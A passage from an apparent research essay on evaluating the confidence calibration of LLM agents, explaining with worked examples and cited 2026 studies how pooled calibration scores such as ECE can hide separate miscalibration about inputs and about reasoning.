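Dai and Wang calculated both d' and meta-d' from confidence and correctness, the method Cacioli rejects, so their ratios don't measure how efficiently the models used their evidence. The comparison between scales still has some value because their meta-d' by itself measures how well high confidence separates right from wrong answers, and it too was higher on the shorter scale (1.92 against 1.84 for GPT-5.2).

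Prompt wording also affects stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the prompt that asks for an answer and the prompt that asks for confidence. Stated confidence was more stable when only the answer prompt changed (a robustness score of 0.986) than when the confidence prompt changed (0.913).

The three questions in the crossed experiment should therefore use the same scale and differ only in subject. If an agent answers 95 to all three out of habit, a longer scale won't reveal any difference between its doubts about the fare and its doubts about the sum. The experimenters should check how often the agent gives each number before interpreting the scores.

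### From single steps to whole runs

Real agents often take dozens of steps, and confidence in each step does not determine confidence in the outcome. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the whole run, but the run succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

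For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose an agent looks up two fares from the same tool, and each is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, both fares are right 81% of the time. If a stale cache tends to corrupt both together, with a correlation of 0.5, both are right 85.5% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore makes the agent too pessimistic when errors occur together. If the agent's product is far too high, positive correlation can't be the reason, and the agent must have been overconfident about individual steps. Multiplying also assumes that any failed step makes the whole task fail, which isn't true of agents that notice and repair their mistakes.

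Lin and colleagues had an agent estimate at every step whether its final answer would be right. Over 300 runs on questions that required several searches, the estimates of Qwen2.5-32B had an AUROC of 0.591. A simple statistical model that used only the step number reached 0.562. The agent's estimates therefore added little information beyond the fact that longer runs fail more often. Qwen2.5-32B dates from 2024, and most of the runs had only three steps.

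The method in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the three-probability report. A language model splits the claim that the agent completed its task into smaller claims that must all be true. If the task was to repair a program, the smaller claims might be that the reported bug is gone and that the repair caused no new ones. The model attaches evidence from the run to each smaller claim and marks whether the evidence supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. It then rates the claims one at a time, and the method multiplies the ratings.

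King and colleagues tested this approach on runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The table compares it with asking the same judge, Qwen-3.8 27B, for one overall probability.

| Benchmark | Calibration error, one question → multiplied claims | AUROC, one question → multiplied claims |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.66 → 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows) | 0.49 → 0.13 | 0.60 → 0.62 |
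| SkillsBench (long tasks using supplied skills) | 0.41 → 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.65 |

The method greatly improved calibration but was no better overall at telling successful runs from failed ones. Much of the calibration gain may come from multiplying the ratings. Five claims rated at 90% each give 59%, so splitting a task into more claims lowers confidence even if the ratings contain no new information about which runs failed. In a further test, the judge saw the claims and evidence but gave a single overall number, and the calibration error was 0.35, compared with 0.10 when the method multiplied separate ratings.

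The claims could include both "the tool returned the true fare" and "the agent added correctly". King and colleagues did not separate claims about the world from claims about the agent's reasoning, and they checked the final product only against whether the task succeeded. A separate model rated the claims from a record of the run, so the results describe an outside judge's assessment rather than the agent's monitoring of itself.

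### Signals from token probabilities and activations

Other methods estimate the chance of success without asking the agent for a judgement. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) calculates 48 features from the token probabilities over a whole run, such as how they change between steps and how uneven they are within a step. A simple statistical model learns from past runs how these features relate to success. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the model's AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.655 for agents' stated confidence. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the improvement in calibration came from learning that agents usually failed on these questions.

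In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the activations inside three open coding models instead. One method trains a probe to predict success from the average of the activations at the end of each action in a run. Another measures how far the activations move from one stage of the run to the next. The better of the two beat the token-probability features of Zhang and colleagues in all nine combinations of model and task. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the probe's AUROC was 0.814 on command-line tasks, 0.842 on database queries and 0.711 on Python programming, compared with 0.743, 0.743 and 0.655 for the token-probability features.

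These scores measure how well the activations predict success. A probe might score well by recognising hard tasks rather than errors, a possibility that Kumaran and colleagues tested separately for their own probe. Even if a probe does respond to errors, it is trained to treat failures the same way whether the database returned something false or the agent misread a correct result.

Zhang and colleagues name unreliable tools as a source of uncertainty but still combine all the uncertainty into one score. Some methods divide uncertainty by where it arises. UProp, described in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), separates uncertainty about the current decision from uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. This doesn't separate errors about the world from errors in the agent's reasoning, because an earlier false fare and an earlier bad sum are both inherited.

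The paper also describes an approach that separates how much the original request, the agent's actions and the observations it receives each contribute to uncertainty. This is closer to what is needed, but an observation can be false without being uncertain. If a tool returns 410 on every call, an agent that measures uncertainty by how much results vary would find none in its results. The paper cites evidence that tools which supply information make agents overconfident, while tools which verify their work can reduce overconfidence.

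None of these methods has been shown to separate world errors from reasoning errors. The crossed experiment could supply the missing labels. Researchers could train a probe like that of Mammen and colleagues on runs with a single known fault, to predict the fault's source instead of the run's success. They would need to test it on reasoning errors that arise naturally and on kinds of tool fault absent from its training, because it might only learn to recognise how the experimenters planted the faults.

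## Why pooled calibration can hide a failure in either

Most studies of an agent's confidence pool all of its tasks into one calibration score, combining cases that researchers could have scored separately. An agent can get a good pooled score while badly misjudging its inputs, its inference, or both.

### Expected calibration error

The usual score is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort an agent's answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, as in *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research agents on medical tasks. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

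ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 60 answers and gets 48 right, and states 60% confidence on 40 answers and gets 26 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

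The formula averages over the answers in each bin before it takes the absolute value, so underconfidence on some answers offsets overconfidence on others. If the same bins are used throughout, the pooled ECE therefore can't exceed the average of the groups' own ECEs, weighted by size, and it may be far lower. A low pooled ECE doesn't show that any group is well calibrated, though a high one does mean that at least one group has a high ECE.

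The next three cases are illustrations with invented numbers.

### Opposite errors that cancel

Suppose an agent does 500 tasks that test its inputs, such as judging whether a fare is correct, and 500 that test its inference, such as adding long lists of fares it is given correctly. It states 80% confidence every time. It gets 95% of the input tasks and 65% of the inference tasks right, for a total of 475 + 325 = 800 right answers out of 1,000. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero. But the agent is underconfident by 15 percentage points on the input tasks and overconfident by the same amount on the inference tasks.

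The pooled score is zero only because the two kinds of task are equally common.

| Tasks that test inputs | Tasks that test inference | Overall accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.89 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.71 | +0.09 |

An operator who tested this agent on the even mix would expect 200 wrong answers per 1,000 tasks. If real use were 20% input tasks and 80% inference tasks, the same agent would give 290. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an agent with constant confidence q and accuracy a has an ECE of |a − q|, so anything that changes the overall accuracy changes the ECE.

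*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that an agent that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though that confidence gives no information about any particular answer.

The Brier score partly reflects the problem. It is 0.160 for this agent on the even mix, and would be 0.1375 if the agent stated 95% confidence on input tasks and 65% on inference tasks. But a reader who sees only 0.160 can't tell whether the tasks were hard or the agent was wrong about its own abilities.

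The errors cancel only when both groups fall into the same bin. If the agent stated 75% on input tasks and 85% on inference tasks, the groups would fall into different bins and the ECE would be 0.20. Cancellation is therefore most likely in models that use only a few confidence levels, like those Dai and Wang tested.

### Two wrong judgements with a correct product

In the second case, every task requires both true inputs and valid inference. The agent states a 90% chance that its inputs are true and a 60% chance that its inference is valid. The actual rates are the reverse, 60% and 90%. If the two are independent and errors never cancel, the chance of a right answer is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 under both the stated and the actual rates. The agent states 54% confidence in its final answers and gets 54% of them right, so its final answers are perfectly calibrated even though its estimates for inputs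 and inference are each off by 30 percentage points.

The error matters once the agent has to repair a failure.

| Cause of failure | Failures per 1,000 tasks implied by the agent's estimates | Actual failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| False inputs only | 60 | 360 |
| Invalid inference only | 360 | 60 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 460 | 460 |

After a failure, the agent would put the chance that its inference was invalid at 400 / 460, or 87%. If redoing the inference and checking the inputs take the same effort, it would redo the inference first. That alone would correct only 60 of the 460 failures, while checking the inputs alone would correct 360. The agent blames its own reasoning too often because it overrates its sources, which is the opposite of how people who overrate their own judgement blame the world.

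Sorting the tasks into groups would not expose the error, because every task has the same two weaknesses. Researchers have to ask the agent about each component separately, as they do when it reports three probabilities before feedback. Each component then shows a calibration gap of 0.30.

### Recognising hard tasks without recognising errors

In the third case, an agent does 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones. It states 90% confidence on the easy tasks and gets 450 right. On the hard ones, it states 50% and gets 250 right. Its calibration is perfect overall and in each group.

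Its pooled AUROC also looks respectable. The 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones make 210,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 450 × 250 = 112,500 of them, and the two have equal confidence in 85,000. Counting ties as half gives (112,500 + 42,500) / 210,000, or about 0.74, which is close to the AUROC of Gemma's stated confidence on trivia questions.

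Within each group, however, the agent gives every answer the same confidence, so both AUROCs are 0.5. Its confidence indicates only which kind of task it faces. That is enough to send all the hard tasks for checking, but not to pick out the 250 that need it. If the easy tasks tested inputs and the hard ones tested inference, the pooled AUROC of 0.74 could be mistaken for an ability to notice both kinds of error.

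Lin and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. If confidence and correctness both depend on a third variable, such as the length of a run, AUROC can be high even when confidence adds no information about correctness once that variable is known. In their experiment with simulated household tasks, successful runs finished early, while failing runs tended to continue towards the 50-step limit. For runs by Qwen3.5-9B, a statistical model that used only the step number predicted success with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the agent's own estimates. The agent could therefore have scored much better by lowering its estimate at every step, without detecting any mistakes.

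### Groups that depend on the outcome

These cases suggest scoring each kind of error separately, but measuring calibration only among world errors is misleading. If researchers select only runs that failed because of a false input, every final answer is wrong, so accuracy is zero and the ECE equals the agent's average confidence. An agent that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time would appear overconfident by 0.80. It would get a perfect score only by stating 0% on every failure.

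Statisticians know this problem from weather and economic forecasting. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated an ideal forecaster, who made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist", who added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. When the researchers kept only the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist appeared better, with an error of 1.61 against the ideal forecaster's 2.12.

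*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a simpler example from a supermarket. Every item that sold no units on a given day had a sales forecast above zero, so all the forecasts in that group were too high, even if the forecasts as a whole were calibrated. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast before looking at the outcomes, as ECE does when it sorts answers by confidence.

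*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites recent studies that still score forecasts only when an extreme event has occurred, which rewards exaggeration because false alarms are not penalized. Matta and colleagues use a model's wrong answers as an example of a subset on which a calibrated model is miscalibrated. Their arithmetic is correct, but any model with confidence above zero would fail the same test. Their broader claim, that calibration on a whole benchmark does not guarantee calibration on a particular topic or level of difficulty, does not depend on this example.

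Looking at confidence only on errors can make an underconfident agent seem seriously overconfident. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence in its first wrong action in a household task was 0.856. But over all actions, right and wrong, its average confidence was below its actual success rate at each of the 50 steps. For the same reason, the high confidence that Theron found at the first wrong step of a solution is informative mainly because Theron compared it with confidence at correct steps.

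Grouping estimates by the fraction of the run completed also makes the groups depend on the outcome, though less obviously, because that fraction, unlike the step number, depends on when the run ends. In the runs that required several searches, Lin and colleagues found that at the first step Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 0.166 about its final answer. When they grouped its estimates by the fraction completed, it appeared overconfident in the first quarter. Two thirds of the runs had three steps, so their first step came a third of the way through. Only longer runs had a step in the first quarter, and they failed more often. The agent succeeded in 77% of the three-step runs and 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

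Researchers therefore have to define the groups before they know the outcome, either by the kind of task or by the component they ask about. Both outcomes also have to be possible within each group. In the crossed experiment with fares, the trials with a planted false fare form a group defined in advance. But the inputs are false in all of them, so calibration on the question "Are your inputs true?" would again reduce to average confidence. To measure calibration, the experimenters have to combine trials with false and true fares.

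The share of false fares affects the result. An agent whose tools are normally right 90% of the time might sensibly state 90% confidence in a fare it can't check. If the experimenters make half of the fares false, the agent will appear overconfident by 40 percentage points, mostly because it didn't know how often they had planted faults. They could tell the agent the rate in advance, or plant faults about as often as they occur in real use. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it compares the agent's confidence in true and false fares regardless of how common each is.

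Selecting only failures is legitimate when measuring attribution, because attribution applies only to known failures. Yang and colleagues also select by outcome when they compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. This gives the models equal accuracy, but leaving out the other questions changes the share of right answers at each confidence level, so the resulting score does not measure either model's calibration on its own.

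### Evidence from agents and language models

The first case has a close counterpart in real agents. For Qwen2.5-32B, Lin and colleagues found a pooled calibration error of 0.125 over 954 estimates of final success. The agent was underconfident by 0.096 in the early steps and overconfident by 0.286 in the late ones. When the researchers adjusted its estimates to match the success rates observed at each level of confidence, the pooled error fell to 0.028, but the late overconfidence hardly changed. A developer who saw only the pooled figure would think the adjustment had solved the problem.

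Pooling can hide a failure even when errors do not cancel. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered the same questions, was overconfident at every step, yet its pooled error of 0.248 was well below its overconfidence of 0.608 at late steps. The late figure is based on only 13 estimates.

The results on the household tasks were closer to the second case. Over the last ten of the 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its individual actions was 0.311 too low, while its confidence in the whole run was 0.420 too high.

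The same experiment also produced a nearly constant estimate with almost perfect calibration. Llama 3.1 8B's estimates of success had an AUROC of 0.293, which means that the model tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed. The same adjustment brought the calibration error below 0.001 and the AUROC to 0.498, because it turned almost every estimate into the average success rate. Judged by calibration alone, the adjusted estimates would have been the best of the four methods compared.

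In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) audited a separate program that reads the beginning of a coding agent's run and predicts whether it will succeed or fail. If the program is at least 95% confident, it stops the run to save money. To look for differences between agents, Cao trained the program on nine agents and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for each of the ten agents across almost 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified.

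On average, the program's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.019 when it predicted success and by 0.106 when it predicted failure. Some of this arose because the agents succeed at different rates. After Cao corrected for each agent's actual success rate, the pooled gaps fell to 0.017 and 0.042. But three combinations of agent and prediction still had gaps above 0.10:

| Agent | Prediction | Gap after correction | Pooled gap for that prediction |
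|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Success | 0.142 | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Failure | 0.111 | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Failure | 0.105 | 0.042 |

Large gaps can appear by chance among 20 combinations, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from only 41 predictions. The gaps for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the confidence threshold. But these checks reused runs from the same collection, and a second benchmark did not reproduce the result. On that benchmark, the program made no success predictions for GPT-5 mini, and its 45 failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 were too few to be conclusive. Cao also found no broad tendency for the gaps to differ between agents. The audit therefore supports only the conclusion that a small pooled gap can coexist with a few large local ones.

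Researchers can check for gaps like these only if they know which groups to compare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method for finding the groups. For each question, they subtract the model's confidence from 1 if its answer was right and from 0 if it was wrong. A small neural network then learns to place questions close together when these differences tend to be similar. Averaging the differences among neighbouring questions shows where the model is overconfident or underconfident. Artificial data with one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated cluster looked almost perfectly calibrated when pooled. The method's estimates of the local errors had a 0.95 correlation with the true values.

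They then applied it to 12 language models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. In those 18, the worst region contained 41% of the test questions on average. They located the regions with training data and measured the errors on separate test data, which limits the risk of mistaking noise for a pattern. But the study covered only base models.

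Differences in reliability between kinds of question also matter when a system acts on its confidence. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) tested a group of models that answers only when its estimated reliability passes a threshold. With one threshold for a whole benchmark, 97% of the group's chemistry answers were right, but its accuracy on law questions and three kinds of reasoning problem was between 71% and 81%.

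Calibration tests can also miss contradictions between a model's judgements of a whole problem and of its parts. Matta and colleagues gave a reasoning model questions that require two facts in sequence. Once the model is given the first fact, the rest should be at least as easy as the whole question, but in 31% of cases the model was less confident about the rest than about the whole. They measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, so some of these contradictions may be sampling noise. Changes that reduced the model's calibration error did not reduce the contradictions.

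These studies show that pooled scores can hide large errors within individual groups in practice. Their groups are steps, agents, topics and regions of similar questions, and none of the studies compares judgements about inputs with judgements about inference. They therefore do not prove that the same thing happens when judgements about world errors and reasoning errors are pooled.

### Calibration within many groups at once

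Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires an agent to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. For each group g and each confidence level p, it requires

P(right, given confidence p and a task in group g) = p

In practice, researchers allow a small tolerance. The groups can overlap, since a task might test inference and also have more than ten steps. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed the standard to protect people from discrimination by systems that predict events such as loan repayment. It proved that, for any collection of large groups, some predictor meets the standard and is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

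One way to reach the standard is to find a group and confidence level where confidence and accuracy differ, shift the confidence there by the difference, and repeat until no large gaps remain. In the first case above, this would raise the agent's confidence from 80% to 95% on input tasks and lower it from 80% to 65% on inference tasks.

The standard would not reveal the failure of the agent in the third case, because that agent is already calibrated on both easy and hard tasks. Researchers would still need the AUROC within each group to detect it. The standard would reveal the second agent's failure only if researchers applied it to the separate judgements about inputs and inference.

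Someone also has to choose the groups, a limitation that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out to remove. To correct an agent's confidence while it is working, the system has to identify which group the current task belongs to. It can't detect whether a quiet fault has occurred, so it can't use "tasks with a false input" as a group. It can group by whether it is asking the agent about inputs or about inference, because that information is always available.

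### When a pooled score is enough

A pooled score is enough if an operator cares only about the total number of wrong answers and the mix of tasks is stable. The first agent's 80% correctly predicts 200 errors in 1,000 tasks with the even mix. A pooled score also requires researchers to label only whether each final answer was right, whereas judging inputs and inference separately requires a label for each. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that calibration should become a standard part of benchmark reports, and a pooled score is the easiest way to start. However, they also consider ECE increasingly insufficient for agents.

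Pooled scores are also less noisy. ECE counts every random deviation as an error, so it is too high in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated agent spread its answers evenly over ten confidence bins, its ECE would average about 0.03 with 1,000 answers, 0.045 with 500 and 0.145 with 50. Splitting the data into smaller groups can therefore make even a perfectly calibrated agent look worse.

Lin and colleagues checked for this by simulating an agent with perfect calibration at every step. Noise alone typically gave its worst step an ECE 2.2 times the pooled value. The ratio for Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence was 2.3, so it is no evidence of a problem. They found the shift from underconfidence to overconfidence only when they looked at signed gaps, meaning average confidence minus accuracy. These gaps can be estimated from far fewer cases than ECE.

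These advantages do not justify reporting only the pooled score. The mix of tasks often changes between testing and use, and an agent choosing a repair needs to know which of its judgements to doubt. Readers can use the signed gap for each group to calculate the overall gap for any mix, but they cannot recover the group gaps from the overall figure.

Comparing models by ECE can mislead because ECE partly reflects accuracy. If two models state 100% confidence in every answer, the more accurate one gets the better ECE, although neither shows any awareness of its errors. Yang and colleagues found that the larger one model's advantage in accuracy, the larger its apparent advantage in calibration tended to be. Over 40 comparisons, the accuracy gap and the ECE gap had a correlation of −0.67, which is negative because a lower ECE is better. When they controlled for accuracy, the model that had seemed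 better calibrated often turned out to be worse calibrated.

A minimum report would give separate scores for each group, the number of cases, intervals that show the uncertainty, and the mix of tasks. For the first agent, with real use expected to consist mostly of inference tasks, it could look like this:

| Group | Tasks tested | Share of expected use | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap (95% interval) | AUROC |
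|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 500 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.15 (−0.17 to −0.13) | 0.50 |
| Inference | 500 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.65 | +0.15 (0.11 to 0.19) | 0.50 |
| Expected mix | 1,000 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.71 | +0.09 (0.06 to 0.12) | 0.50 |

The AUROC column shows that the agent's confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either group. For two-way verdicts that differ in difficulty, meta-d' would allow a fairer comparison. If tasks require both true inputs and valid inference, as in the second case, the report should have a row for each component and one for the final answer.

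Researchers should calculate the intervals by resampling whole runs, as Lin and colleagues did, because all the estimates within a run share one outcome. With only 50 inference tasks, the interval for this agent's overconfidence would widen to between 0.02 and 0.28. Researchers should still report small groups, along with their sizes. Lin and colleagues computed ECE only for steps with at least 30 estimates, which excluded the fifth and sixth steps, where the agent was most overconfident.
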